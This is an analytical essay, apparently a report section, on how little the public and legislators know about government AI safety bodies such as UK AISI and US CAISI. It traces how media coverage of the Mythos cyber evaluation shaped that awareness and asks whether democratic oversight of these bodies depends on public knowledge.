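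A few members of Congress know the centre well. In February 2025, when the new administration seemed likely to gut what was then the US AI Safety Institute, the Republican senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran pushed back, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). Young had sponsored a bill to establish the institute in law and was willing to change the institute's name in the text to win support. MeriTalk reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who had co-led a bipartisan task force on AI, later announced his own bill to make US CAISI permanent.

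These four are far from representative of the other 531 members of Congress. Their knowledge is on record because they proposed bills about the centre or defended it when it was under threat. Their colleagues may know just as much and have had no reason to show it, though that seems unlikely for most of them.

### Officials and security specialists

Surveys of officials tend to ask about the officials' own agencies. In April 2026 Market Connections polled 105 federal decision-makers in IT and cybersecurity for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports that only 28% were highly confident that their agency could use AI agents securely, and 22% said their organisation had not settled who was accountable if an agent caused a security incident. Booz Allen sells technology services to the government and could profit from such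 doubts. The figures also measure confidence in agencies that use AI, not knowledge of the agency that evaluates it.

The most thorough survey of specialists is by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. IST sent 350 invitations for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It recruited people through professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and offered each person $150 for completing the survey. All respondents were based in the United States. About 87% had worked for the federal government, typically for about ten years, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

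This group should be more likely than any other to know about US CAISI. But only 9% of those with government experience, or about nine people, had worked in the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. Nearly half had worked in the Defense Department, where someone can spend a career on military AI and have little contact with a small office in a standards agency.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the respondents broadly wanted safeguards and had little confidence that institutions were ready to provide them. When asked about the main shortfalls in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. Almost none of the 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons thought the government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

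The written answers come closer to US CAISI's work. Many respondents were concerned that the government could not independently test AI systems or verify what they do. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted a related worry, that dependence on the industry's expertise would let companies capture their regulators. Testing models is the centre's main job, so some respondents may not have known that it existed. Others may have known that it had a budget of about $10 million and could test closed models only with the developer's agreement, and decided that this did not give the government an independent capacity. The published answers do not show which respondents knew about the centre.

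The respondents rated testing and evaluation highest among ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, with 74% giving it four or five out of five in the detailed results (79% in the summary). Their support for testing is little evidence of how much they know about the office that carries it out.

IST acknowledges weaknesses in its sample. People who agree to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and those they recommend are likely to share their views. Recruiting this way would raise the measured level of knowledge. Its effect on confidence is harder to predict, because people who worry about AI may be more critical of the institutions that deal with it. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI until scientists agree that it is safe.

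Optional sections make the samples smaller still. In one such section of IST's survey, 85% wanted oversight before AI systems reach certain cyber capabilities and 93% favoured some regulatory standard for cyber risks, but only 42 of the 111 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered that section. A Russian-language article, *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей*, presents both figures as the views of all 111, which would mean that about 94 specialists wanted early oversight instead of about 36.

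### Firms

The companies that develop frontier models negotiate with these bodies, so they clearly know about them. For the much larger number of firms that sell or use AI, the closest measure is a Japanese survey about the government's AI guidelines for business, not the country's AI safety institute. *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the results of an October 2024 online questionnaire that received 80 responses from 70 firms.

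The respondent's department knew of the guidelines in 79% of responses, but only 54% knew of the accompanying checklist and worksheet, and 9% had used them. Slightly more than half did not know of any international guidelines on AI. Firms can evidently recognise the name of an official document without having read much of it, and they could easily know of an official body without knowing much about it.

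Even the 79% is probably too high for Japanese firms in general. The ministry sent the questionnaire through three industry associations it already dealt with, which it chose because many of their members worked with AI. About 61% of the responses came from IT and communications companies. Firms that ignore their association's emails are also less likely to have read government guidance, and they would not appear in the results. Apart from these biases, the sample of only 80 responses gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

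The ministry's survey contains one small piece of direct evidence about AISI, the Japanese institute. Asked about problems in using the guidelines, one of the 80 respondents complained that several parts of government had issued their own and asked for a single national version. The respondent wrote that AISI's guidelines, by contrast, were clear about their status. The question did not mention the institute, so this is a case of unaided recall, eight months after the institute's founding. The other 79 respondents had no particular reason to bring the institute up, so their silence does not mean that they had never heard of it.

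### Are policy audiences well informed?

The evidence supports only the claim that some specialists in each audience are well informed. Examples include the MPs who asked about statutory powers and incident reports, and the sponsors of the American bills. Legislators are probably more likely than the public to recognise the institute's name, if only because ministers keep mentioning it in their answers. But legislators also have to follow health, tax, defence and other subjects, and most do not work on AI.

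Most MPs would probably recognise UK AISI's name on a list, but far fewer could say whether developers have to give it their models. Members of Congress are probably less likely to recognise the American centre, since its budget is much smaller than the British institute's. No survey has tested either guess, and none of the surveys here covers journalists, who inform many legislators, officials and experts.

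Finding out how much MPs know would not be hard, because polling firms already survey them regularly. Savanta interviewed 100 MPs for its *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) and weighted the results by party, region, age, length of service and the marginality of their seats. A client could pay to ask MPs in such a survey which part of government tests advanced AI models and whether developers are legally required to take part. With 100 MPs, the margin of error would be at most about 9 points, small enough to show whether most of the House knows the answers or only the members who already ask about the subject.

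## How do people come to know about these bodies?

Few people are likely to learn about an AI safety body from the body itself. In December 2023, Yoneyama and colleagues asked 1,000 Tokyo residents how often they got information about AI from various sources. Online news sites came first, with 20.5% using them almost daily, compared with 18.1% for the mass media, 15.4% for social media and 13.1% for video-sharing sites. Only 0.7% used official government websites that often.

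The survey predates Japan's institute, so none of the seven could have been reading about it. Counting only almost-daily use also understates the reach of official sites, because it excludes someone who reads one government report a year. The researchers recruited from an online panel, which probably raised the figures for online sources. Still, these limitations are unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 30 to one. Most of what people know about government AI tests probably reaches them through journalists, who depend on what the testers, the developer or ministers choose to release.

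### One test, three descriptions

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is a good case to follow because it attracted unusual attention and several people described the same result within days. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its findings on 13 April.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

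The institute cautioned that these results do not show whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. Mythos also failed to complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

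The institute did not explain in the post how it had obtained the model, whether Anthropic could have refused, or what the institute could have done about a worrying result. A technical post is not the obvious place for these details, and security specialists may not have minded the omission. But most of the other writers who relied on the post left them out too.

The AI Security Institute's general description of itself lists access to models before release among its resources, but doesn't mention that developers grant this access voluntarily. The institute also claims "privileged access to their development approaches", which is hard to reconcile with the New York Times' report that institute researchers are not told how companies train their top models. The companies may share some details and withhold others, but an outsider cannot tell which.

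On 15 April Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, described the result in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The institute had called Mythos "a step up" over earlier models. The ministers called it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed, and did not mention that the test networks were undefended.

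The ministers also wrote that the institute judged frontier models' capabilities to be doubling every four months instead of every eight, a figure that was not in the institute's post. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* later reported that the institute's estimates were for cyber capabilities, and that in February the institute had put the doubling time at 4.7 months. The ministers may have rounded this or used a newer estimate, but a business leader could easily take their sentence to mean that AI was improving that fast in everything.

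On 21 April, Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. She told them that the institute had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). "Incrementally" may have been a poor choice of word, because she called the result "a clear escalation" in the next sentence. She linked to the institute's post and the ministers' letter, but readers who did not follow the links would have had a misleading impression of what the institute found.

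Neither letter mentioned that the institute lacks legal powers. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that building the institute "ensures" that the government can have an independent assessment of current AI capabilities, but that is true only while developers cooperate. Less than five months later, Anthropic released a new version of Mythos without submitting it to the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

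### How journalists framed it

Journalists could draw quite different stories from the institute's post. The trade publication Computing ran an alarming one, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The headline puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word appears neither in the institute's post nor in the article below the headline. The article did report that the institute had tested the model under controlled conditions, with explicit instructions and network access, but it did not mention that the tests had no defenders.

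Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, focused on the missing defenders and wrote that the "jury is still out" on whether Mythos was as threatening as Anthropic claimed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* concentrated on the institute's advice to organisations, such as keeping software up to date and controlling access to systems. The fullest of these accounts was The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, which included the main caveat, "weakly defended", in its headline and explained the failure on Cooling Tower.

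Both articles have some basis in the post, but they could leave readers with different ideas of what the institute had concluded. A reader of Computing might think it had raised an alarm, while a reader of Quinn might think it had eased existing fears. This makes it harder for either reader to judge whether the institute had done its job well.

Law firms also passed the story on to their clients. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* sensibly summarised the evaluation as supporting "a middle position between hype and dismissal". Wiggin's *Cyber Security* listed the institute among the select users to whom Anthropic had made Mythos available. This correctly indicated that Anthropic controlled access, but it made the institute sound like a customer rather than a government body.

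Pinsent Masons' later piece, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, made the opposite mistake. It is mainly about an incident during the institute's own tests, but according to a picture caption, the institute tests frontier models "to make sure they are safe to be put into public use". The nurse in Leeds who thought that the institute licenses models could have got the idea from a caption like this.

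### A line in a story about a company

In general news, the institute tends to appear as a supporting character. In May it tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported this for the broadcaster ARY News. He opened with Anthropic and its claim that the model was too powerful for general release, and then introduced the institute as the source of the new results. (Anyone who had learned in April that Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower was out of date a month later.)

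Publications for political readers can take the same approach. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026), an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, starts from Anthropic's decision not to release the model. This is reasonable, since the company had made the news and the danger gave people a reason to read on. But readers can follow a story like this without remembering who tested the model.

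Even heavy coverage of a model could leave very few people with useful knowledge of the body that tested it. The figures here are invented, but if 40% of adults saw a story about Mythos, half of them saw one that named the institute, and one in five of those still recognised the name a month later, then 4% of adults would recognise it (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2). If one in ten of those people had also learned that developers can refuse to cooperate, that group would be 0.4% of adults. The real shares are unknown, and people may see several stories.

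The New York Times feature of May 2026 was different because the institute was its subject. The Indian Express and Malaysia's The Star reprinted it, the latter as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so it reached well beyond the Times's own readers. It covered the institute's history, staff, pay, research and limits in much more detail than a news item could.

It also said that the institute "has no regulatory power". In the version in The Indian Express, this comes in the 25th of 29 paragraphs. Before that, readers see the staff described as partly "weapons inspectors", who usually have some right to inspect, and read Rishi Sunak's remark that companies can't be left to mark their own homework. Halfway through, the reporter hints at the institute's limits by noting that most governments have no system for reviewing AI like those for drugs and cars. Someone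 who stopped reading there could still think that the institute can insist on seeing a model. The later sentence doesn't fully correct that impression, because it leaves out that developers can refuse access.

| Account (2026) | How it described Mythos | Mentioned that the test networks lacked defenders | What it told readers about the institute's powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 13 April | "A step up" over earlier models | Yes | Nothing |
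| Kendall and Jarvis, 15 April | "Substantially more capable" | No | Nothing |
| Computing, April | "Unprecedented" attack capability | No | Nothing |
| The Decoder, April | "A significant leap" | Yes | Nothing |
| Black, 21 April | "Incrementally more capable" | No | Nothing |
| The Indian Express (New York Times), May | Able to complete a 32-step attack much faster than a skilled human | No | It has no regulatory power |

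These are a few of many accounts, and most were for people who work in business, technology or security. More of the British public probably heard about Mythos from the BBC or a national newspaper than from these. The accounts show how the same result can change as people pass it on, but not how often the public heard about the institute's powers.

### Reports, ministers, campaigners and chatbots

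People can also go directly to what these bodies publish. UK AISI links to its Frontier AI Trends Report at the top of its web pages, including the Mythos post. The link helps someone reading about one evaluation find the wider picture, but it only reaches people already on the institute's website. The institute's stated purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, so it may be unfair to expect it to educate the public as well.

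Ministers have sometimes blurred the distinction between informing governments and informing the public. In July 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing to raise awareness of the risks of AI. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Feryal Clark, pointed to the National Security Strategy, an official analysis of long-term risks and the founding of UK AISI. She correctly described the institute's purpose as equipping governments, but did not mention any public information campaign.

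Japan's institute also directs most of its outreach at specialists. Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists talks to the business federation Keidanren, to an AI governance association and at several symposiums. More than 30 organisations take part in its working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. In February 2026 it held a public meeting about its evaluation software, partly to raise awareness of the software and of the companies' task force working on it. About 100 people attended in person or online. The institute also put a video about robotics on YouTube. These activities are sensible priorities for a body of about 30 people that mainly writes guides for firms, but they are unlikely to reach many of the Tokyo residents who get their AI news from news sites.

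Developers describe outside testing in their system cards, which are long reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The contents list of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card shows a subsection on external testing of the model's autonomy starting on page 44, and the chapter's conclusion on page 46. A determined reader can find the subsection, but the developer decides how to describe the testing and how much space to give it, and has little reason to dwell on its freedom to refuse such testing.

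Ministers and their spokespeople reach a larger audience, but they too have an interest in how the institute looks. When it emerged in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called the institute the best-funded in the world and promised that the UK would "continue to test the most advanced models" (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all*). The spokesperson did not mention that keeping the promise depended on the developers. Because ministers fund the institute, they have an obvious reason to praise it and less reason to bring up powers they have not asked Parliament to give it.

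Campaigners have the opposite incentive. A group that wants compulsory testing has to explain that testing is currently voluntary, so its supporters may learn this fact, which most of the accounts of Mythos omit. For example, the title alone of D'Sa's petition for a statutory institute implies that the institute has no basis in statute. Campaigners may also exaggerate the danger or underrate what voluntary testing achieves. They also have to reach people first, and that petition reached few, with only 39 signatures.

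Chatbots could become an important channel, since many people now ask them questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Chatbots learn from existing text, and some also search the web, so they can pick up journalists' mistakes. Smith's *Claude Mythos Scores 73% on Expert CTF, Completes Full 32-Step Network Attack*, which carries an "AI-Generated" label and credits The Decoder as a source, shows how this might happen. It kept the caveat that Mythos had been tested only in undefended, simulated environments, but it called the tester the "UK AI Safety Institute", the out-of-date name that The Decoder had used in its opening sentence.

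Researchers could ask the leading chatbots each month which part of the British government tests advanced AI models, and whether developers have to take part. The answers would show what the chatbots tell people, but not how many people ask. The companies that make the most popular chatbots also have a conflict of interest, because the institute tests their models.

### Names that hinder recognition

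Anyone who notices one of these bodies in the news then has to remember its name. Britain and Japan both use the abbreviation AISI. The United States and Canada have both used CAISI, and the latest American abbreviation, CAISSI, only adds an S. The British and American governments have also renamed their institutes.

The British name change may be especially easy to miss because the abbreviation, "AISI", stayed the same. In April 2026, 14 months after the change, Computing used the old name in its headline and the new one in its text. The Decoder used both in one article. Wiggin used the old name when summarising a ministers' letter that used the new one. The technology blogger Simon Willison also used the old name when he recommended the institute's report to his readers in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026).

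In September LBC still wrote "AI Safety Institute" in its own text, a few paragraphs above a government statement about the "AI Security Institute". A reader could easily conclude that these were two separate bodies.

Even close partner bodies can be slow to register a change of name. In a March 2026 report, Japan AISI still called the American body "US AISI", nine months after the Commerce Department had dropped that name, though the report did include the international network's change of name.

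It is also hard to keep track of who is in charge. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, which reported on the April letter, called Kendall the business secretary. She was the technology secretary, and UK AISI was part of her department. The error was small, but a reader who wanted to complain about the institute might have written to the wrong minister.

Some journalists avoid the problem by describing the body instead of naming it. In May The Decoder called UK AISI "Britain's AI safety agency" in a headline. This is arguably more helpful to a newcomer than the official name, but a reader who remembered the phrase might not tick "AI Security Institute" on a pollster's list. Confusion over names probably makes the public look somewhat less aware of these bodies than it is. It can't explain why people don't know that developers may refuse access, since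 hardly any of the Mythos coverage mentioned it.

### What searches, page views and article counts can show

Researchers could measure some of this without a survey. They could collect every British news article about Mythos from April and May 2026 and record whether it named the institute, used the current name, explained what the institute does and mentioned that access is voluntary. They would need to weight the articles by audience, since one BBC report may have more readers than 50 trade articles. This would estimate how many people had the chance to learn each fact. It would overstate how many learned it, because some readers only see the headline and others forget.

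Search data are easier to get but harder to interpret. Google Trends scales searches from 0 to 100 relative to their own peak, so a rise from 10 searches to 20 can look the same as a rise from 10,000 to 20,000. A jump after 7 April would suggest that the news had made people curious about the institute, but some searches would come from job applicants, and some for "AISI" could be about the American Iron and Steel Institute. A low figure would not necessarily mean low awareness, because people who already know what the institute does have no need to look it up.

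Wikipedia publishes view counts for each of its articles. The most informative comparison would be between the institute's article and Anthropic's over the same weeks. If Anthropic's views rose sharply in April and the institute's barely moved, that would support the idea that people noticed the company but not the institute that did the testing. However, the counts measure visits, not individual people, so a few dozen students and journalists could produce much of the traffic to an obscure article. The counts also leave out everyone who learned about the institute from the news and did not look it up on Wikipedia.

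## Does democratic scrutiny depend on public awareness?

Democratic scrutiny of a public body means that elected representatives and the public can question it, judge its answers, and act if the answers are poor. Most public bodies are obscure, but political scientists have several explanations of how a democracy can control them even when most of the public has never heard of them.

The argument that low awareness weakens scrutiny of AI safety bodies runs as follows:

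1. AI safety bodies influence decisions that affect everyone.
2. Public bodies with this kind of influence should answer to someone who can question them and impose consequences.
3. Elected politicians decide what to look into partly by what the public is worried about.
4. People cannot direct their worry at a body they do not know exists.
5. So an AI safety body that few people have heard of gets less scrutiny than it should.

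This reconstruction combines ideas from several writers, and it is hard to find anyone who makes the whole argument about AI safety bodies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, comes closest. He rated UK AISI and five other ways of governing AI against six standards from political theory. He rated the institute's accountability "adequate", one step below the "strong" he gave American regulation of AI in medical devices. One of his reservations was that when a developer refuses to let UK AISI test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. That reservation concerns what outsiders can find out rather than how many people have heard of the institute, and Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

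*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the related complaint that people outside the AI companies can usually ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

The conclusion also depends on nothing else making up for the missing public concern, an assumption the list leaves out. Most of the serious objections are to this assumption.

### Do these bodies influence anything?

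One could object that AI safety bodies don't decide anything. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, describes it as "not a regulator". Scrutiny should arguably go to the developers and ministers who do decide.

But a body can have a lot of influence without making the final decision. Developers change their safeguards in response to UK AISI's tests, and ministers used its findings on Mythos to warn businesses. Other governments also copy it. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney called the institute a template for others, The Star reported. Someone from the institute met Australian government leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own body the following year. Shen helped to organise the visit, so she may overrate its effect, and Australia might have opened one anyway.

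UK AISI's choice of what to test also matters. In the founding paper, the UK government listed the effects of AI on society, including bias and discrimination, among four early priorities for testing. In 2025 Kyle said that bias was not the institute's job. Someone who fears that a model will unfairly reject her job application could then no longer look to the institute for help, while someone who fears chemical weapons still could. Ministers set up the institute by their own decision, so Parliament did not legislate for either set of priorities.

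So the premise holds, provided that "influence" includes advice and the choice of which dangers to look for.

### Who should they answer to?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, but Bovens thought they had to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

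Publishing a report is therefore not enough for democratic scrutiny. Anyone could read UK AISI's findings on Mythos, but readers had no right to further explanation. If the institute's director appears before a committee of MPs, the committee can ask follow-up questions and criticise the answers in a report that the government must read. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI companies, arguing that a record of who took a decision provides only "answerability" unless it can lead to a correction or a sanction.

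One objection is that UK AISI already has a forum that holds it to account. It answers to a minister, the minister answers to Parliament, and MPs answer to voters at elections. Voters do not need to have heard of its officials, any more than they need to know who negotiates fishing quotas.

This is a good reason not to expect voters to supervise the institute themselves. But the chain works only if the people further up know what to ask and can tell who was responsible. Bovens calls the difficulty of identifying who was responsible "the problem of many hands". Suppose a developer refuses access, the institute tests the model only after release, and a minister then tells Parliament that Britain tests the most advanced models. All three have contributed to a false impression, and each can blame the others. An MP who does not know that access is voluntary will probably accept the minister's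 answer.

Because no statute protects UK AISI, ministers can easily change its remit, cut its budget or close it. Parliament has much less power to hold the institute to account, because no law sets out duties that MPs could accuse it of neglecting.

Bovens (2005) included the general public among the forums that an official might feel obliged to answer to. In 2007 he was cautious about whether reporting to citizens and interest groups amounts to full accountability, because they often have no way to pass judgement or impose sanctions. Voters can remove a government, but very few will choose a party for its handling of UK AISI. Public concern probably matters mainly through its effect on MPs and ministers, who can take more targeted action.

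### Do politicians wait for the public to worry?

Politicians clearly pay some attention to what voters will notice. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observe that US congressional committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. This gives chairs a reason to investigate things their constituents have heard of. Congress also carries out a good deal of oversight that no complaint or scandal prompted, which is consistent with public concern being one reason for oversight among others.

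A harder objection is that politicians respond to opinions that people do not hold yet. The political scientist V. O. Key called this "latent opinion" in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), and R. Douglas Arnold built a theory of legislators' behaviour around a similar idea in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). A minister knows without polling on UK AISI that voters would be furious if the institute had overlooked a model that helped someone poison a city's water. She may therefore watch the institute closely even if hardly anyone has heard of it.

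Arnold's theory also suggests when this will fail. To punish a politician, voters have to notice a bad result, connect it to something the government did, and connect that to the politician. A rival or a journalist may point out much of this to them. But if a minister expects nobody to be able to connect a cyber-attack with a rushed test eight months earlier, she has little to fear from voters' anger.

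Politicians can also guess at public opinion in ways that suit them. When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, a spokesperson told the trade publication SC UK that the institute's new focus put it "precisely where the British public expects it to be", and Kyle made much the same claim. They may have been right, since many people would probably put biological weapons ahead of bias if asked to choose, but few people had an opinion that could have contradicted them.

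Latent opinion therefore gives ministers good reason to avoid an obvious disaster, but much less reason to worry about whether the testers had enough time with a model or looked for the right dangers.

### Can somebody else raise the alarm?

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways legislators can oversee public agencies. They can routinely inspect an agency's work for problems ("police patrols") or wait for affected people and groups to complain ("fire alarms"). Fire alarms take less work for legislators, and can look like neglect from outside. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) adds that the prospect of complaints can deter an agency from misbehaving, and that Congress can make it easier for particular groups to complain.

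If a handful of companies, campaigners and researchers can watch government AI safety bodies and tell legislators when something goes wrong, it doesn't matter that most voters have never heard of these bodies.

The people who raise alarms are not neutral, though. Bawn points out that the groups affected by regulation usually want more extreme policies than either the legislators or the agency. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly a government body tests AI models. Developers want a 2, campaigners want a 9, and a legislator who wants a 6 cannot tell how strict the testing is. If the groups lose nothing by complaining, the developers will complain whenever testing is stricter than 2 and the campaigners whenever it is laxer than 9. At any level between 2 and 9, the legislator hears both complaints and learns little from them.

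The legislator learns more from complaints if each side loses something by complaining, such as staff time or a reputation for honesty. Suppose each side now complains only if testing is more than 3 points away from what it wants. The developers will complain if it is above 5, and the campaigners if it is below 6. If only the campaigners complain, the legislator can work out that testing is at 5 or lower and ought to be stricter. If both complain, it is between 5 and 6, which is close to what she wants.

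This reasoning assumes that both sides know what the body does. Suppose testing is at 3, and the campaigners have never heard of the body or cannot see how it tests. The developers are satisfied and the campaigners are unaware of the problem, so nobody complains. If both groups were well informed, at least one would object whatever the level of testing. The silence ought to worry the legislator, but she will more likely take it as a sign that all is well.

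Developers will rarely be unaware in this way. In the model that Bawn discusses, an organised group understands an agency's decisions without extra effort, while an unorganised group has to make an effort to find out about them. AI companies would know immediately if testing became too demanding, but the public would have no such warning if it became too lax. An alarm system that only developers know how to use could make oversight worse by leading legislators to think that every problem with testing is excessive strictness.

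Scrutiny also depends on someone responding to complaints. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that political scientists knew much less about why individual legislators decide to intervene than about the rules that let groups complain. Each legislator may want more oversight but prefer to leave the work to a colleague. D'Sa's petition for a statutory institute got no reply from the government.

### Trusted advice and watchful citizens

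Ordinary people may be able to take part in oversight without knowing much. In 1988 Californians voted on five rival ballot measures about insurance. Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like well-informed voters. The industry's position was a cue that let them decide without studying the details.

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins developed this into a general theory of how people learn from others. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines whether legislators give up control when they delegate decisions to experts. Bawn summarises their three reasons for believing a source: it has taken a costly action, it would be penalised for lying, or it is known to want the same thing as the listener. Their book *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) applies similar reasoning to voters. Someone who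 trusts a doctors' association could adopt its view of UK AISI without reading any evaluations.

This is a strong objection to the idea that every voter has to understand AI testing. But the Californians had a ballot paper in front of them, so they knew there was a decision to make. Few people ask for advice about an institute they have never heard of, and their usual advisers won't offer any unless they know about it themselves.

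Cues can also be ambiguous. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give US CAISI more money and support. A voter might find this convincing, because a stronger tester could cause trouble for the company. But a company might also support a tester because it prefers voluntary testing to binding regulation. A voter who knew nothing else about US CAISI would not know how to interpret OpenAI's support.

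Michael Schudson's *The Good Citizen* (1998) makes a different case against expecting too much of people. He compared citizens to parents at a swimming pool, who watch nothing in particular but will act if a child gets into trouble. Most people have jobs and families, and can reasonably skim the news and pay attention only when something seems wrong. Such a person could ignore UK AISI for years and still be a good citizen.

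Schudson compares citizens to parents watching children at a pool, who can see when something goes wrong. But a failure in AI testing may produce nothing visible for a long time, and when harm comes it may look like an ordinary fraud or cyber-attack. Citizens also rely on journalists or specialists who know enough to recognise trouble and tell everyone else.

All these theories allow most people to know little as long as some people know a lot. In *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found that wealthier and better-educated Americans tended to know more about politics, and that people who knew more were more likely to take part and better able to connect their votes with their interests. If a few people monitor government for everyone, they will probably notice the problems that affect people like themselves.

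The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), drawing on conversations with dozens of specialists, found that evaluation methods were particularly poor at assessing AI's effects on minority communities. Many evaluators also thought that current practices served companies better than they served the public or regulators. People in minority communities had good reason to complain, but could do so only if they knew that the tests existed and what the tests left out.

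Delli Carpini and Keeter studied general political knowledge, and the pattern may differ for a body as obscure as UK AISI. If hardly anybody knows about it, wealthy voters may be no better informed than poor ones. The larger gap in knowledge would be between voters and the companies whose models UK AISI tests.

### When the victims do not know

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from affected people, works best when they know who harmed them. A factory owner who is denied a permit knows which office denied it. But people are not notified when the government tests an AI model badly, so those harmed as a result may not know that the testing was at fault.

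Imagine that criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital knows that somebody attacked it. Before it could complain about the government's testing, it would have to learn that the attackers had used AI, which model they had used, and that the testers had missed the weakness or never had access to the model. Suppose that investigators find the AI in half of such attacks, identify the model in a fifth of those, and discover a failure of testing in a tenth of those. Only one attack in 100 would then produce a complaint about the testing (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one such complaint after 20 attacks is

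1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. The figures are invented, but several fairly ordinary obstacles can keep an alarm silent for a long time.

The investigation is harder still because small changes to a product can override its safety features, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out. The version that did the damage may therefore not be the one UK AISI tested. UK AISI also keeps some results secret because they contain sensitive material, so the hospital might not be able to find out what the testers knew.

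A reporting system could help a great deal with this. If 20 hospitals each sent a piece of evidence to the same office, its staff might notice a pattern that no single hospital could see. In 2023 the UK government suggested that UK AISI could support a clear process for researchers and the wider public to report harms from AI. In April 2026 Rost wrote that the UK still had no effective system for reporting AI incidents. Hospitals could use such a system without having heard of UK AISI, as long as they knew where to send their reports.

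People who are not victims can also raise the alarm. An employee may reveal, or a rival may complain, that a company withheld a model, and an independent researcher may find a dangerous capability that the government missed. In September 2026, the public learned without a victim coming forward that Anthropic had not submitted its latest Mythos model to UK AISI. But whoever raises the alarm has to know that the institute exists and that a missing test matters.

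Oversight that relies on complaints may come too late even when it works. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision means being able to prevent it. Delay is a particular problem for bodies that are supposed to give early warning of weapons and large cyber-attacks, because complaints may reveal a failure of testing only after the harm that the testing should have prevented.

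### Would fame make the testing worse?

Some distance between expert bodies and public opinion may be healthy. A famous institute could come under pressure to test whatever was in the newspapers, or to announce a result before it was ready. Bovens warns that too much democratic control can squeeze the creativity out of public managers and leave "rule-obsessed bureaucracies". People might also accept or reject a well-known institute's findings according to party. In the American polls, support for government testing seems to rise and fall with voters' opinion of the president in charge of it.

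These are good reasons to protect the findings. MPs should not vote on whether Mythos can break into a company network, and a minister should not be able to change the answer. But many of the other questions are not technical, and voters can reasonably disagree with engineers about how much risk is acceptable, which dangers deserve scarce staff, and how much the public should be told. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for a British AI bill, including who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

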